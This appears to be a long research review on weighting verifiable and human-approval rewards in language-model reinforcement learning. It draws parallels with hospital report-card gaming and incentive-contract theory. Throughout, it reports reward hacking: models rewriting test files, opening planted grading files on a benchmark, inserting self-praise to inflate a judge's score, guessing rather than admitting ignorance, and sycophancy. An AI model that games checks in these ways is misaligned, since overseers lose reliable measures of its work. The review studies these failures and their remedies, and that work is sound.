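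Sycophancy is the exception. Both preference models gave about the same score to a reply that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to one that didn't, although the quality measure rated the sycophantic reply much lower. The policies could have become more sycophantic without losing approval, but their tendency to adopt the wrong suggestion barely changed. The covariance formula for small updates explains why. Training increases a behaviour only if it is correlated with higher reward, so the preference models' failure to penalize sycophancy was not enough to increase it.

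This evidence is limited because larger reward models, not people, supplied both the preference labels and the measure of quality, and because the policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A judge from another model family agreed with the quality measure on about 86 percent of comparisons. The runs also had no verifier, so they show how approval rewards fail but not how an approval reward competes with a verifiable one. The closest test of that is still *Tulu 3*, where adding a preference score to the verifiable reward gave worse results on school maths than the verifiable reward alone. In a much larger model, DeepSeek-AI similarly recorded programming scores falling as its helpfulness reward rose.

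More preference data made the scores harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues generated 64 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest approval score. With preference models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42 percent of the gain in approval was unbacked, compared with 17 percent for models trained on 80,000.

### Can a partial check hold approval in place?

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model trained to predict how computer environments behave learned to exploit the language model that judged it. It began to insert praise of its own work, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making its predictions more accurate. The developers responded partly by adding a rule-based check.

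The developers made three changes. They used a program to check some of the predictions, told the judge to require an exact match for content that has only one right form, and showed the judge only the predicted output, without the model's reasoning. They don't report a run with the program alone, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The other two changes may account for most of the effect, since the program has only a tenth of the weight and covers only part of the data. The judge also rates fidelity to a real environment rather than how much people like a reply, though confident self-description could plausibly inflate either kind of rating.

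Wang and colleagues tested a partial check more directly by auditing a random share of replies in some runs. For each audited reply, they replaced the approval score with the quality score and subtracted a penalty if approval had exceeded quality by too much. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed constant.

| Share of replies audited | Size of fine | Wins against the starting model |
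|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits cut the unbacked share of approval from 0.41 to 0.20, but independent judges saw almost no improvement in the replies. Frequent audits with small penalties did better, partly because a rare, large penalty produces an extreme negative advantage, so a handful of replies dominates the update. The auditor was a reward model. A verifier can audit only prompts with a checkable answer, and those may not be the prompts where flattery is rewarded.

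### When training does not take the easy route

Several runs improved every reward at once. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general requests with scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all three scores rose by 18 to 23 points out of 100. These scores tend to rise together, so the policy had little opportunity to raise one at the expense of the others. But a single preference model, ArmoRM, produced all three scores in both training and the final evaluation. If the policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors, its evaluation scores would have risen too.

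A weak starting model may also have little accuracy to lose. With the same three maths rewards that lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8 to 16 percent and its format score from 20 to 98. Unlike Qwen3-4B, it had not yet had instruction training, and learning the required answer format may have helped it get credit for problems it could already solve.

Difficulty seems to matter outside maths as well. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from supplied passages, with one reward for correctness and another for citing sources. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-4B's correctness score rose from 52 to 59 as its citations improved. On ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, its correctness fell from 22 to 18. In one case, the passages named the person the question asked for, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government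 department without giving the name.

The training algorithm made a large difference too. The untrained model's accuracy was 56 percent. With fixed weights, it fell to 38 percent under GRPO, but only to 53 percent when training standardised each reward separately, and to 54 percent under PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict rewards. Adding the three rewards together therefore does not necessarily cause the 18-point loss seen under GRPO.

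Some models learned to satisfy both rewards. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be correct and to stay under 128 tokens. It learned to reason within that limit and still solved at least 55 percent of its problems, which was less than the 77 percent it reached when trained for correctness alone but far better than guessing.

Habits that approval rewards encourage may also stop growing once a different stage of training begins. Wang and colleagues examined successive public versions of the open models Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Heavy use of formatting, the behaviour that earned the most unbacked approval under their Qwen preference model, became more common during preference training in all three. It stayed level in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards and no preference model.

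In one case, using a larger model delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on correctness plus the planted reward for negative answers. For most of the run, its accuracy was around 70 percent, matching that of a model trained on correctness alone. It then fell to 4 percent, so a shorter run would have made the combination look safe.

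## Can outcome rewards be gamed as well?

In the runs where accuracy collapsed, the correctness reward was sound, but a second reward drew the model away from correct answers. Many outcome measures are less sound. A model can pass a test without doing the task, just as a hospital can lower its published death rate without saving more patients.

### Turning away the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could use only what was in the records. Surgeons who see that a patient is frailer than the records show can protect their rates by declining to operate.

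Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, for both bypass patients and heart attack patients. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can choose whom to accept, whereas hospitals treat whoever arrives with a heart attack. If the report cards made surgeons selective, patients accepted for bypass surgery should have become healthier as a group, with no similar change among heart attack patients.

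The records fit that prediction. Bypass patients became 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill relative to those in other states, judged by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients showed no such change.

Bypass surgery also became more common after a heart attack, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks by roughly half a point from 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in the other.

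Earlier studies had found large improvements in the results of bypass surgery in New York. Dranove and colleagues point out that those studies counted only patients who had the operation, so they left out anyone a surgeon turned away. Deaths per operation can therefore fall even while patients who need the operation fare worse.

The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, and something else may have changed in the two states at the same time. But the study still found harm to sicker patients when the researchers used only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland for comparison.

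*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, describes similar evidence from a survey that asked New York heart surgeons about two equally risky patients. One needed a bypass, for which the state published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it did not. Two thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

Publication doesn't always have this effect. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes*, studied 111,431 bowel cancer patients in England. According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), they found no evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients or manipulated data, and deaths after planned surgery fell substantially. The study compared periods before and after publication,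 so better data or generally better care could explain part of the fall. In *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, most trainees believed that both avoidance and gaming happen, though they were giving their impressions, and only of heart surgery.

### Better figures for the same care

A hospital's figures can also improve while it treats the same patients in the same way. Since October 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Suppose 20 of a hospital's patients return and the expected number is also 20. If the hospital starts recording more of its patients' other illnesses, the expected number might rise to 25. The ratio of actual to expected returns then falls from 1 to 0.8, although the same 20 people came back.

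Something like this happened nationally after Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses that a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 24 in January 2011, a change described in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues found that the longer lists lowered risk-adjusted readmission rates. After they allowed for the change, the apparent improvement in the conditions that Medicare penalised was 48 percent smaller. When they also allowed for different starting rates, the remaining improvement was statistically indistinguishable from that in two comparison groups.

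Hospitals could have produced this result without cheating, because many may have listed real illnesses that the old form had no room for. But they also had reasons to make their patients look sicker, and the total effect doesn't show how much of the extra recording was honest.

The readmission count can also miss returning patients. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary, explains that a return counts as a readmission only if the hospital billed both stays as inpatient. Hospitals keep some patients "under observation", often on the same wards as inpatients, but bill those stays as outpatient care.

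Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the first conditions Medicare penalised. Readmissions fell by 1.48 percentage points under the official definition, from 22.1 to 20.7 percent, but by only 0.66 points when observation stays were included. The official figures also showed the penalised conditions improving 0.35 points more than other conditions, a difference that disappeared when observation stays were included.

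Several of the same researchers tested whether hospitals were hiding readmissions to escape the penalty, and largely rejected the idea. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, reasoned that hospitals dodging the penalty would expand observation mainly for the penalised conditions. Across 7.2 million hospital stays, the share that were observation stays grew from 2.2 to 4.0 percent for those conditions and from 4.2 to 5.8 percent for comparable ones. The difference in growth was statistically significant but only 0.02 percentage points a month.

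Hospitals would also have lost money this way. Billing a stay as observation can cut the payment by more than 75 percent, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000 for a whole hospital. Wright and colleagues think Medicare's auditors are a more likely cause, because the auditors were demanding repayment for short inpatient stays.

Hospitals may have gamed the measure to a small extent. Wright and colleagues cite an evaluation in which hospitals that had escaped penalties used observation more for heart failure patients who returned just before the 30-day limit than for those who returned just after it. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, followed 9.9 million patients and linked the programme to a 1.4 percent decrease in readmissions among those who came back to an emergency department. Hospitals sent home some patients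 with conditions that usually call for admission.

Of the three routes, only the avoidance of sick patients has strong evidence of deliberate gaming. Longer diagnosis lists and observation stays also distorted the figures, but mostly for other reasons. A model in training can likewise game a check without intending to, because training reinforces any response that passes, however the model produced it.

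### Passing the check without doing the task

Outcome rewards can also be gamed, though developers often assume that verifiers are hard to exploit because a program, rather than a person, assigns the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the scores are objective but narrow. A check of the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it, so a policy can guess and then make up the reasoning. In programming tasks, a policy can write code that works only on the tested cases, or alter the tests themselves.

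*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a simple example. A language model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The verifier checks only the last pair, so 111111111121 earns the same reward of 1 as the right answer.

Such a reward gives right answers and shortcuts the same score, so both become more probable by the same factor in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the model's responses are fully right at the start and 23 percent are right only in the last pair. After strong optimization, nearly every response will pass the check and the reward will be close to its maximum, but only 8 percent of responses will be right.

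In that calculation, a partial check leaves the balance between right answers and shortcuts unchanged. In practice, a policy may shift towards the shortcut, especially if the shortcut is easier to repeat. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return a solution and an unchanged copy of the test file. The verifier ran the solution against whatever test file the model returned. Under this reward, the model stopped solving the puzzles and rewrote the tests instead. The hacking rate stayed above 96 percent with a KL coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The model had first learned from worked examples, a tenth of which contained this trick, so it did not have to discover the shortcut.

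Finished models take shortcuts too. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests in each of 89 programming and system-administration tasks, then recorded whether a model opened those files. With no special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. With a general warning against unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0 percent for GLM-5.2, but rose to 59.8 percent for Gemini. Even when the instructions forbade reading the folder, Gemini opened the files in 16.3 percent of tasks.

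For these rates, Roth and colleagues count any access to the planted files as a hack, including a case in which Claude Opus 5 openly reported what it had read and offered to redo the task without it. But they miss any shortcut they did not plant.

The rate of cheating also depends on the benchmark. The same researchers ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. On one, the tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by writing code to fit the tests, and the models did this on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On the other, they cheated on at most 2 percent. No single figure can therefore describe how often current models cheat, and it is not possible to tell from these figures which training reward produced the behaviour.

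Task difficulty has a more consistent effect. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on tasks that took models longer to solve, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern in text-based games. In the earlier training runs, accuracy also fell proportionally more on harder problems.

Adding checks helps only if the new ones are reliable. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, and used a much larger model to judge the results. They report a hacking rate of 48.1 percent for a reward they call "outcome-only", which scored the form of the response and favoured refusals without checking the answer. It was therefore not an outcome reward in the sense used here.

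When Yao and colleagues used a reward that matched keywords from a reference answer, 25.5 percent of the smallest model's responses to clear-cut questions counted as hacks, compared with 11.9 percent for a model 16 times larger. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the smallest model's rate to 27.7 percent, because the model could name objects without having looked for them. The extra check reduced hacking on questions about charts, where another model judged whether the evidence was really in the image.

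### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

An outcome reward can cause harm even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns $p$ on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, most of which grade answers as either right or wrong, and the same reasoning applies to training.

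For example, GRPO might sample a group of eight responses in which one admits ignorance and seven guess. If every guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the group produces no update. If one guess happens to be right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven responses get −0.38 each, including the honest one. Training can therefore make admitting ignorance less likely but never more likely.

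*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of factual questions to compare a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. The right-or-wrong reward was 1 or −1 rather than 1 or 0, but GRPO's normalisation makes the two equivalent. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B without documents to consult.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
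|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones, while training on human feedback (RLHF) produced fewer of both. Which reward was weaker depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Wei and colleagues supplied documents, the right-or-wrong reward reduced wrong answers from 54.1 to 47.7 percent, slightly below the 49.6 percent for RLHF, but the model still almost never answered "I don't know."

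With a penalty of $c$ for a wrong answer, guessing earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so a model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For the three-level reward, $c$ is 1 and the threshold is one half. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed three-level rewards often ended up declining every question. Early in training, most guesses on hard questions are wrong, so GRPO strongly favours declining. Once a model declines every time, all the rewards in a group are 0, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from and can't get the model to answer again.

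The surgeons in New York faced this kind of incentive. Deaths counted against them but refusing patients did not, so some refused the hardest cases. A right-or-wrong reward has the opposite fault, because refusing to answer scores no better than answering wrongly.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, so a model could earn the maximum reward by declining every question. After training, the model declined 55.2 percent of questions in one set and 27.5 percent in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept the answers it was confident about because this let it reach a high reward with the least change to its behaviour. The method therefore depends on whatever keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

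Another remedy asks the model to state its confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a reward that subtracts the squared error of a stated confidence $q$ from the score for correctness:

$$R = V - (q - V)^2$$

where $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30 percent, and −0.4 if it claims certainty. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving its likeliest answer. Developers can compute this reward from the same right-or-wrong check, so correcting the incentive to guess does not require human judgement.

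### Can a human signal correct a verifier?

A partial check is harder to repair, because another source must supply the information it lacks. In the digit example, right answers and shortcuts earn the same outcome reward, so even a small approval reward would determine which of them training favors. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, an approval advantage of 0.5 for right answers would multiply their odds against shortcuts by $e^5$, or about 148. The share of passing responses that are right would rise from 8 to 93 percent. If people preferred the shortcuts by the same margin, that share would fall to less than a tenth of a percent. Approval can therefore correct a verifier only where people, or the model that predicts their preferences, can detect what the verifier misses.

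Images are a favourable case for combining the two rewards, because people can easily recognise a poor picture. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the right arrangement. Generators trained on that check alone often drew the right objects against a simplified or missing background. Adding a score that predicts human preference brought back richer scenes while keeping the objects.

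Liang and colleagues report that the second reward made the hacking milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over after long enough training, so they recommend stopping early. Their evidence is mostly sample images rather than measured hacking rates. The delay may also be partly due to slower progress on the check. One generator reached 0.92 on GenEval when they trained it on GenEval, human preference and a third score together, compared with 0.98 when they trained it on GenEval alone.

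In the same experiments, Liang and colleagues found that hacking was typically more severe with verifiable rewards than with human preference rewards, so approval is not always the weaker reward. Generators trained on human preference alone still learned tricks, such as repeating favoured colours and styles. A KL penalty solved neither problem. It slowed training, but the images had similar faults once the reward reached the same level.

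Damani and colleagues used examples of good work instead of approval scores. Their method, called VARL, trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The reward is

$$R = V \times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration. A response has to pass the verifier and also resemble the examples. The discriminator keeps learning throughout, so if the policy starts to overuse a trick, the trick itself becomes a sign that the policy wrote the response.

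VARL was tested on a bug-fixing task, with human repairs as demonstrations. A model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50 to 65 percent and kept the changes about as small as human repairs.

On the arithmetic puzzles, VARL cut the rate of test-rewriting from more than 96 percent to about 1 percent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. Hacking increased briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. Multiplying the two rewards worked better here than adding them, because when they were added, the model still received the verifier's point for altering the test file.

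The demonstrations for the puzzles came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so this result shows the value of good examples rather than of human judgement. Altering the test file also left an obvious trace in the discriminator's input. A developer could have prevented the problem by running the original tests, as Damani and colleagues did in a comparison run that performed slightly better. It would be much harder for a discriminator to detect a program that looked like an ordinary solution but worked only on the tested cases.

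## How should the weights be set?

A human signal can correct a verifier only if it has some weight in the total reward, but too much weight reduces accuracy. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s, for employees whose pay depends on several measures of their work. Medicare sets such weights by regulation, and AI researchers have searched for good ones by experiment.

### What incentive theory recommends

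Banker and Datar (1989), in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation*, studied an employer who can't observe effort but has several measures that respond to it. A measure deserves more weight if it responds strongly to effort and varies little for other reasons. For correctness ($v$) and approval ($p$), if their errors are unrelated, the ratio of the weights is

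$$\frac{w_v}{w_p} = \frac{s_v/\sigma_v^2}{s_p/\sigma_p^2}$$

where $s$ is the average rise in a measure from a little more effort and $\sigma^2$ is its variance when effort stays the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that more careful work raises the average verifier score by 0.2 and the average approval score by 0.3, and that the scores have variances of 0.25 and 1, respectively. Dividing each gain by its variance gives 0.8 and 0.3, so correctness should get about 2.7 times the weight of approval. Because approval scores vary more, the ratio of effective weights (weight times standard deviation) is only about 1.3 to 1.

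This formula assumes that an employee can do only one thing, which is to work harder. A policy can also raise its approval score by flattering people. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a measure by its distortion as well as its risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use Baker's idea in a model where an employee divides effort among several tasks. The best bonus rate for a single measure is

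$$\alpha = \frac{|f|\,|g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ lists how much each task contributes to the employer's true goal, $g$ lists how much each contributes to the measure, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the measure rewards tasks in the right proportions and 0 if the measure is unrelated to the goal. The employee's aversion to risk is $r$.

Suppose the two tasks are getting the answer right and charming the user, and only the first has value, so $f = (1, 0)$. An approval score with $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and, with no noise, a best rate of 0.6. A verifier with $g = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of 1, but with enough noise that $r\sigma^2 = 1$, its best rate is only 0.5. The verifier is still the better measure, because at these rates the joint gain to employer and employee is 0.25 with the noisy verifier and 0.18 with the noiseless approval score.

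With both measures available and no noise, the employer can choose weights that pay each task exactly what it is worth. The answer depends on the value of charm:

| Value of charm | Weight on correctness | Weight on approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

The weight on human approval should depend only on what approval reflects that the verifier doesn't measure. The weight should be positive if that is mostly clarity and tact, and zero or even negative if it is mostly flattery, even though approval also rises when answers are right.

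The risk term matters less for a model than for an employee, who would want higher pay in return for an uncertain bonus. Consistent scores are also a poor reason to give a preference model a large weight, since its errors are mostly systematic.

A developer can estimate the weights without observing effort. When updates are small, the combined reward that correlates most closely with true quality produces the largest gain in quality for a given amount of movement from the reference policy. The best weights are then the coefficients from a regression of true quality on the two rewards, comparing responses to the same prompt. Experts would have to grade a sample of responses to measure quality.

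For example, suppose half of the responses are correct, approval has a variance of 1, and correct responses score 0.4 higher on approval. The covariance between the two rewards is then 0.1. If the experts' grades have a covariance of 0.25 with correctness and 0.1 with approval, the best weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for approval. Approval rises with the experts' grades here only because correct responses get higher approval. If the grades' covariance with approval were 0.2, the best weights would be 0.96 for correctness and 0.10 for approval.

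Such a regression describes the policy that wrote the responses. If flattery is rare at the start, it will hardly affect the coefficients, and training may then make it common. Wang, Du and colleagues found that later gains in approval mostly stopped reflecting better quality. Developers would therefore need to grade new responses and recalculate the weights during training.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) considers how a supervisor's judgement can make up for a flawed objective measure. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece and added a bonus based on management's view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year the bonus was half of a worker's pay.

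In their model, real work raises the objective measure by an amount $\mu$ that changes from day to day and averages 1. On some days hard work barely moves the measure, and on others a little work moves it a lot. If the employer uses this measure alone, the best bonus, as a fraction of the value of the work, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}(\mu)}$$

If $\mu$ is 0.5 on half of the days and 1.5 on the rest, the best fraction is 0.8. If $\mu$ is 0 on half of the days and 2 on the rest, the best fraction falls to 0.5. A verifier that tests some problems thoroughly and others loosely is similarly inconsistent, so it should get less weight than its average accuracy alone would justify.

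Baker and colleagues also let the supervisor adjust the weight on the objective measure after seeing the work. In AI training, a judge could similarly read a program that passed its tests and reduce the reward if the code works only on the tested cases.

Their best-known result does not apply to AI training. They show that a very good objective measure can make a subjective bonus impossible, because a firm that can manage without the bonus has little to lose by refusing to pay it. A training program, however, always applies the reward it calculates. Their main model also assumes that the supervisor judges the worker's contribution accurately, which users often can't do. In another of their examples, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers had authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Users whose approval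 sets the reward are more like those customers than like a well-informed supervisor.

Firms seem to follow some of this advice. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined car dealership managers' contracts and found that firms tended to base the main bonus on the measure with the best combination of low risk, low distortion and resistance to manipulation. They used other measures to balance the incentives that bonus created. A developer who did the same would usually make the outcome reward the main one on checkable tasks. However, the contracts show only what firms chose, not whether other weights would have worked better.

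Approval may also influence a model in ways the reward formula leaves out. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to a test even without a bonus, because good scores can lead to a higher salary later. Developers create a similar indirect incentive when they choose among versions of a model by their popularity with users, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update. Choosing versions this way favours approval even if the reward formula used within each training run gives approval no weight.

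### Asking the people served

Theory can turn a goal into weights, but it can't determine what the goal should be. Trenaman and colleagues surveyed Medicare patients online in March 2022 to find out what they value. Of those invited, 1,025 people (56 percent) completed the survey. Each answered nine scored questions, each time choosing between two imaginary hospitals described by distance, cost to the patient, and a rating of one to five stars in each of the four HVBP domains.

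The researchers estimated how much each rating changed the chance that a patient would choose a hospital. On their scale, moving from one star to five was worth 3.25 for clinical outcomes, out of 6.59 for all four domains together, which gives outcomes a weight of 49 percent. The other weights follow in the same way:

| Domain | Medicare's weight | Patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical outcomes | 25% | 49% |
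| Safety | 25% | 22% |
| Patient experience | 25% | 21% |
| Spending | 25% | 8% |

Patients gave their own experience only slightly less weight than Medicare does. They gave outcomes more weight, mostly by giving spending less. The change would still reverse the ranking of the two invented hospitals. Hospital A, with its happier patients, beat hospital B by 42.5 to 37.5 under equal weights, but hospital B, with its better survival, wins by 46.2 to 44.8 under the patients' weights.

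The effect on real payments would be modest. Trenaman and colleagues calculated that using the patients' weights would have moved nearly $86 million in 2019, less than 5 percent of the money Medicare redistributed. The 1,830 hospitals that lost money would have lost $47,000 each on average, and the 922 that gained would have gained $93,000. The gains went disproportionately to large, urban and teaching hospitals, so weights that match patients' wishes could widen the gap between these hospitals and small rural ones.

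The survey measured what people want when they choose a hospital for themselves, which may be why Medicare's spending counted for so little. The weights also apply to star ratings, not to the points in Medicare's formula. If a star represents a larger difference in care in one domain than in another, patients may have been judging the size of that difference as well as the domain's importance.

A survey like this differs from an approval reward, although both are based on people's preferences. Someone can say in advance that accuracy matters far more than friendliness and still give a thumbs-up to a friendly wrong answer because they can't see the error. A developer could set the weights by asking users to choose between assistants that differ in accuracy and manner, and use the verifier to check accuracy. The developer would then need to convert the stated weights into effective weights.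 The survey would also leave out people who don't use the model but are affected by its answers.

### How Medicare revised its own weights

CMS has changed its view of how much patients' opinions should count when it rates Medicare Advantage plans, the version of Medicare run by private insurers. It gives each plan one to five stars and pays bonuses to plans with at least four. The rating is based on a weighted average in which a health outcome, such as controlled blood sugar, has a weight of 3 and most process measures have a weight of 1.

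CMS raised the weight of measures of patient experience, complaints and access from 1.5 to 2 for the 2021 ratings, and to 4 for the 2023 ratings, to give patients' voices more emphasis. In a rule issued in April 2023, it cut the weight back to 2 for the 2026 ratings, citing a better balance between types of measure and consistency with its other quality programmes.

So for three years, a measure of experience counted for more than a measure of health. Suppose two plans are rated on one measure of each kind, and one plan has four stars for the outcome and two for experience, while the other has the reverse. With weights of 3 for the outcome and 2 for experience, the plan with better outcomes wins by 3.2 to 2.8. With weights of 3 and 4, it loses by 2.9 to 3.1. The reasons CMS gave concerned priorities and consistency, not whether plans had pleased their members at the expense of their health.

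CMS set weights more statistically in its Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating, a public rating separate from HVBP. From 2016 it sorted measures into groups and used a latent variable model to set the weights within each group. The model assumes that all the measures in a group reflect one hidden quality, and it gives more weight to measures that correlate strongly with the others. One measure came to dominate the safety group. When CMS prepared new ratings in 2018, the dominant measure changed from a composite of complications to complications after hip and knee replacement. Some hospitals' ratings would have changed sharply, and CMS postponed publication.

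Since 2021, CMS has simply averaged the measures within each group, a change it said would make the method simpler and the emphasis on each measure more predictable. It sets the group weights by policy: 22 percent each for mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 12 percent for timely and effective care.

The abandoned method treated agreement among measures as a sign of importance. This would be dangerous in a reward formula because preference models trained on similar comparisons tend to agree, even in their errors, and such a method would give them more weight than a verifier that disagreed with them.

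### Searching for a weight by experiment

Developers can also train with several weights and keep the best. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a main reward for correct maths answers and a deliberately flawed secondary reward for negative answers. They tried secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run collapsed, though later at lower weights, and ended with nearly 100 percent negative answers and only 2 to 3 percent correct ones, compared with 31 percent correct after training on correctness alone.

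They also tested weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on a larger model and with a reward for brevity. Each score is the share of problems the model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | Secondary reward | Correctness alone | Equal weights | Secondary weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Brief answer | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
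| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3-4B | Brief answer | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.213 |

A weight of 0.1 was safe in only one of the four cases, Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward. A developer who had tested it there would have been wrong to assume it was also safe on the smaller model or with the brevity reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse in the other runs, so even the safe case might have collapsed in a longer run.

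The larger model may have been safe because it learned to solve problems before it discovered the shortcut. When no response in a group is correct, GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the effect of a small weight. This happens less often to a model that soon gets at least one response right in most groups. But this doesn't explain why the same model collapsed under the brevity reward.

Putting more weight on accuracy helped when Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the others raised final accuracy from 37.5 to 45.9 percent, which was still below the untrained model's 55.9 percent.

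A search for the best weights also needs a way to compare training runs. Total reward doesn't work for this, because changing the weights changes how it is calculated. When the secondary reward is brevity, a developer can compare runs by their accuracy on held-out problems. When it is human approval, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the preference model's faults, such as grading by experts who check the facts. If the developer compares runs by user ratings, the search will favour weights that please users.

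### Letting the weights change during training

Instead of choosing one set of weights, Yuan and colleagues adjust them throughout training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps running estimates of each reward's average $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and recent change $\Delta_i$. From these it calculates three signals:

- Shortfall, $S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)$, is larger when a reward is below the average of all the rewards, $\bar\mu$.
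- Volatility, $V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\sigma_i/\mu_i$, is larger when a reward varies a lot relative to its average.
- Progress, $P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p\,\Delta_i)$, is larger when a reward has stopped improving or is falling.

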